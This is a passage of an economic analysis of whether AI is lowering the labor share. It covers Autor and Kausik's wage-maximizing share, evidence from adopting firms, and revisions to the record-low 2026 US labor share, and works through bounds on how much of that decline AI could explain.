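The wage rises as the labor share falls to a third, then declines if the share falls further. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling both labor and capital doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour worked. They fit a more general version to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for eleven other rich countries since 1995, and estimate that the labor share is above the wage-maximizing level in all twelve. A 1% fall in the US share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of US real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to the falling labor share.

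The estimate depends on the unit of capital. The formula assumes that one unit of capital can do as much of a task as one hour of labor, but Autor and Kausik measure capital in money, and there is no reason a dollar of equipment should be equivalent to an hour of work. If each unit in the example were ten times as large, there would be 2 units per hour instead of 20, and cutting the labor share from 60% to 50% would lower the wage from 0.79 to 0.71. This problem doesn't affect their proof, but it does affect the claim that all twelve countries would gain from a lower share.

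In the more exposed state industries that Johnston and Makridis studied, average pay rose as the labor share fell, which is consistent with the argument. But pay rose by only about 0.2% for each 1% fall in the labor share, less than a tenth of Autor and Kausik's US estimate.

Pay and the labor share can also move in opposite directions in a different model, from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026). In that model, the labor share falls if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is above 1, but wages fall only if it is above about 3. At an elasticity of 2, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.38% and the wage by 0.35%, while the labor share falls by about 1%.

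Autor and Kausik acknowledge that their result requires competition. If the labor share falls because companies have gained power over prices or pay, wages fall with no gain in output to make up for it. Azar and colleagues found signs that employers' power over pay has grown.

Automation can also hurt workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms have the most to gain from automating those jobs. Suppose a worker earns $70,000 but could get only $50,000 at another firm, and an AI system can do the job for $60,000. The firm saves $10,000 by switching, and the worker loses $20,000. The economy has spent $60,000 to free up labor worth $50,000, so it is $10,000 poorer.

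Average pay can also rise while some workers' pay falls. The model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has three groups of workers. Pay falls outright for workers AI can replace, because they compete with ever cheaper AI. It rises in line with GDP for workers tied to producing final goods, and faster than GDP for workers whose labor complements AI. By Tabarrok's rule, such an economy would be a success for labor if the second and third groups gained more than the first lost.

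### Which versions of the claim survive

The claim that the gains go to capital can be stronger or weaker, depending on how much of each extra dollar of value added workers receive. In a firm with a labor share of 60%, workers receive nothing if the gains go entirely to capital and less than 50 cents if they go mostly to capital. If the claim is only that capital gets a larger share than before, workers receive less than 60 cents, since any amount below that lowers the labor share.

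The claim that capital receives all the gains does not hold in general. The wage bill grew in the exposed state industries, and European adopters paid higher wages. Some Korean workers kept part of the time AI saved them, and some customers now build for themselves what they used to buy. The claim may still hold for individual firms. American executives reported in 2025 that AI had raised revenue and left labor costs almost unchanged, though their estimates would miss a small raise.

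The claim that most of the gains go to capital is plausible but unproven. In the exposed state industries, workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. But not all of the rest was profit, and much of the growth came before generative AI was in wide use.

The claim has the best support if it means that capital gets a larger share of value added than before. That requires only that the wage bill grow more slowly than value added, and flat pay in Denmark would have that effect wherever AI raised output. The survey of American executives and the US industry accounts also suggest a falling labor share. But the imprecise estimates by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels imply a small rise, as do the Chinese studies, which mostly predate generative AI.

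## The record-low US labor share and AI's possible part in it

The US labor share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The record came during an AI boom, so economists have asked whether AI is partly responsible. But the share had been falling for two decades before ChatGPT's release, and the effects studies have found at adopting firms are probably too small to explain the whole drop since that release.

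### Two official measures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures the labor share of nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. It publishes a first estimate about five weeks after each quarter and revises it later. In September the BLS put the second-quarter share at 52.8%, a figure Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve Board still used in a November speech, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

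The 52.8% is now out of date, because the Commerce Department updated the national accounts on September 30 and raised its estimates of recent pay. The BLS's new indexes of unit labor costs (pay per unit of output) and output prices imply a second-quarter share of about 53.4%:

Second-quarter share ≈ 53.0% × (124.6 / 132.0) ÷ (124.4 / 132.7) = 53.4%

Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the first-quarter labor share. The BLS cut it to 53.7% in June, and the new indexes imply about 54.0%. The first estimate for the second quarter was 52.9%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

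| Quarter of 2026 | First estimate | Second estimate | After the September update |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7% | about 54.0% |
| Second | 52.9% | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| Third | 53.0% | due December 8 | already included |

These revisions are about as large as the changes from one quarter to the next, so a single quarter is weak evidence. In September the BLS estimated that real hourly pay had fallen 0.1% over the year to the second quarter. After the revisions, it estimates that real hourly pay rose 1.1%.

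The third-quarter share may change too. On November 25 the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised its estimate of annualized GDP growth in current dollars from 5.6% to 6.2%. That would lower the labor share by about 0.1 points, unless the BLS also raises its estimate of pay.

The Commerce Department's measure is lower, with employees receiving 49.6% of gross domestic income in pay and benefits in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

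Gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including government, whose income is mostly pay, and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which involves almost no pay. The Commerce Department also counts only employees' pay, whereas the BLS adds an estimate for the self-employed. If a self-employed plumber earns $80,000 for 2,000 hours of work and employees in the sector earn $45 an hour, the BLS counts $90,000 as labor income and the Commerce Department counts nothing, but both include the full $80,000 in the denominator. In its separate accounts of total factor productivity, the BLS instead assigns part of the income of the self-employed to labor, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Relation of NIPA GDP to BLS Private Sector Current Dollar Output* (2026) explains.

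The Commerce Department's annual figures also show a decline. Employees received 53.0% of gross domestic income in 2021, 51.7% in 2022 and 50.9% in 2025, according to *Shares of gross domestic income* in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. The series starts in 1929, at 49.5% in the version published in 2025. Main Street Independent reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

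### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The BLS measure of the labor share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Axios). Barr dated the start of the long decline to 2001. In the Commerce Department's annual series, the share fell 2.1 points between 2021 and 2025, but 1.3 of those points were lost in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month.

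Economists disagree about the causes of the long decline. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how business income is recorded. For example, a doctor who owns a clinic can take income as profit instead of salary, which lowers the measured labor share without changing what the doctor earns.

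Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate AI. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and slower hiring after the pandemic (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Official figures fit this fairly well. Output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli, quoted by Phillips, similarly found that the return on capital was higher in the years after the pandemic than in the years before it.

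Daco's argument is about where the productivity gains came from. AI could still have lowered the labor share by holding down pay, even if it added little to output.

### Prices in 2026

The labor share changes by roughly the growth in hourly pay minus the growth in both output per hour and output prices. The table shows this calculation for the latest BLS data, with growth at annual rates.

| 2026 | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Output prices | Labor share |
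|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | +5.1% | +1.4% | +4.2% | about 54.0% |
| Second quarter | +4.0% | +2.1% | +7.0% | about 53.4% |
| Third quarter | +2.9% | +3.6% | +2.0% | 53.0% |

The labor share fell in the second quarter mainly because prices jumped. If prices had risen at a 2% annual rate, as they did in the third quarter, the share would barely have changed. Roytburg attributes that spring and summer's inflation to oil. An oil producer that sells the same number of barrels at a higher price has more value added and the same wage bill, so its labor share falls whether or not it uses AI.

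The third quarter of 2025 is more consistent with an effect of AI, since output per hour grew at a rate of 4.5%, faster than pay, and hours worked rose only 0.1%. But productivity figures are volatile, and growth in output per hour slowed to a rate of 1.2% in the next quarter.

### Tariffs and Haver's adjusted series

Tariffs can also lower the official labor share. The BLS counts taxes on production and imports as part of output, even though businesses collect this money from customers and pass it to the government, not to workers or owners. Suppose output of 100 consists of 54 in pay, 38 for owners and 8 in taxes. If a new tariff adds 1 in taxes and prices rise to cover it, output becomes 101 and the official share falls from 54% to 53.5%, while labor's share of what workers and owners receive stays at 58.7%.

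Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the economist Joel Prakken, removes these taxes from the denominator. On this measure, the labor share of private nonfarm businesses fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, then did not decline from ChatGPT's release through the first quarter of 2026.

Prakken's result is the strongest evidence against attributing the record low to AI, because it corrects for a large policy change that coincided with the spread of AI. But the series ends before the second and third quarters of 2026, when the official share fell by about another point, although more than half of that fall came in the quarter when prices jumped. Prakken also raises the possibility that a flat national average could hide a decline among adopters if the share rose elsewhere.

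### Why AI could still be contributing

Prakken expects AI to lower the labor share eventually because AI agents can replace workers in certain occupations almost perfectly and are quickly getting cheaper to use. Such close substitution pushes the overall elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1, so as AI gets cheaper, spending on it rises relative to pay and the labor share falls.

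Industry evidence is compatible with AI having already started to lower the labor share. Highfill and Samuels found that the labor share fell faster in the industries that use AI most, and Johnston and Makridis found that output grew faster than pay in industries more exposed to AI. Both results have the timing weaknesses described earlier, including a pandemic boom that reversed.

AI may also have changed which companies receive income. Daco told Roytburg that AI has so far mostly increased concentration, as large firms take the early gains of a new technology while smaller ones face rising costs. In the 1990s, cheaper software later spread productivity gains through the economy and wages then rose, but Daco sees no guarantee that AI will do the same. In a July speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Barr left open whether AI will widen access to productive work or reinforce existing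 advantages. Ownership matters for the answer because the richest tenth of US households hold 59% of wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3%.

### How far adopters' labor share would have to fall

A simple bound helps to judge how large AI's part could be. If adopters' weight in the economy stays the same and other firms' labor share doesn't change:

Fall in national share = adopters' weight × fall in adopters' share

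About 32% of US employees work at firms that use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey. If these firms also produce 32% of value added, their labor share has to fall 3.1 points to lower the national share by 1 point. Their share of value added is probably somewhat higher, because adopters tend to be large firms, which often produce more per worker. If it is instead 54%, the Atlanta Fed survey's figure for firms using large language models, the required fall is 1.9 points.

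The BLS indexes imply that the national share was about 54.7% in the first quarter of 2024 and had fallen by about 1.7 points by the third quarter of 2026. For adopters to account for the whole decline, at a weight of 32%, their share would have had to fall by about 5.3 points. But some decline was likely anyway. At the pace of Prakken's series from 2000 to 2022, about 0.36 points a year, the national share would have fallen by 0.9 points over the same period. That leaves 0.8 points for AI, tariffs, oil prices and everything else. If AI caused all of that remainder, adopters' share would have fallen by about 2.5 points.

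The next table applies the effects calculated in earlier sections, which start from a labor share of 60%.

| Estimate | Fall at adopters or in exposed industries | National fall, weight 32% | National fall, weight 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| European adopters: 4% more output per worker, no raise | 2.3 points | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| European adopters: 4% more output per worker, 2% raise | 1.2 points | 0.4 | 0.6 |
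| Danish workplaces: 1% more value added, same wage bill | 0.6 points | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| US industries with one standard deviation more exposure | 2.8 points | 0.9 | 1.5 |

At the Census weight, none of these lowers the national labor share by a full percentage point. The last column probably overstates the effect, because a broader definition of adoption includes more firms that use AI only lightly. The last row assumes that AI caused the gap between industries and that adopters differ from other firms by one standard deviation of exposure.

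The largest estimate comes from the survey of American executives. Their answers for 2025 imply that the labor share of value added fell by about 1.2 percentage points at large firms and 0.7 at smaller ones, if firms spend half their revenue on purchased inputs. These averages already include firms that had not invested in AI, so they apply to the whole economy without weighting. But the national share fell by only about 0.3 points between 2024 and 2025. Either it would have risen without AI or, more likely, the executives' figures are too high for the economy as a whole, since some of the revenue they credited to AI may have come from competitors.

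### Growing adopters and the AI investment boom

The bound leaves out shifts of activity between firms. Suppose adopters produce 32% of value added and have a labor share of 50%, while other firms have a share of 57.5%. Adopters would have to grow from 32% to about 45% of value added to lower the national share by one point just by winning customers from other firms. Firms that merely start using AI don't count toward this growth, because adoption alone doesn't change their labor share.

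AI suppliers also affect the national labor share. In an economy with output of 100 and pay of 55, the share is 55%. If new data centers sell AI services that add 1 to output and 0.1 to pay, the share falls to 54.6%, even if no adopter's own share changes. Building the data centers has the opposite effect at first. If construction adds 1 to output and 0.7 to pay, the share rises slightly, to 55.1%.

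Most of the spending on servers has little immediate effect on the labor share because many of them are imported. Net US imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in summer 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to figures by the economist Joseph Politano that Roytburg cites. When a company buys an imported server, the purchase counts as investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import, so GDP doesn't change. Once the server is running, the fees from using it become value added, most of which goes to capital. The boom could therefore lower the labor share more in later years than during construction.

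AI could also change the labor share at firms that don't use it. If it weakened workers' bargaining position everywhere and pay fell 1% at every firm, with output unchanged, the national share would fall by about 0.55 points, but a comparison of adopters with other firms would show no difference. AI can also raise the labor share for a while at a firm that loses customers to an adopter but keeps its staff, which offsets some of the adopter's decline in the national share.
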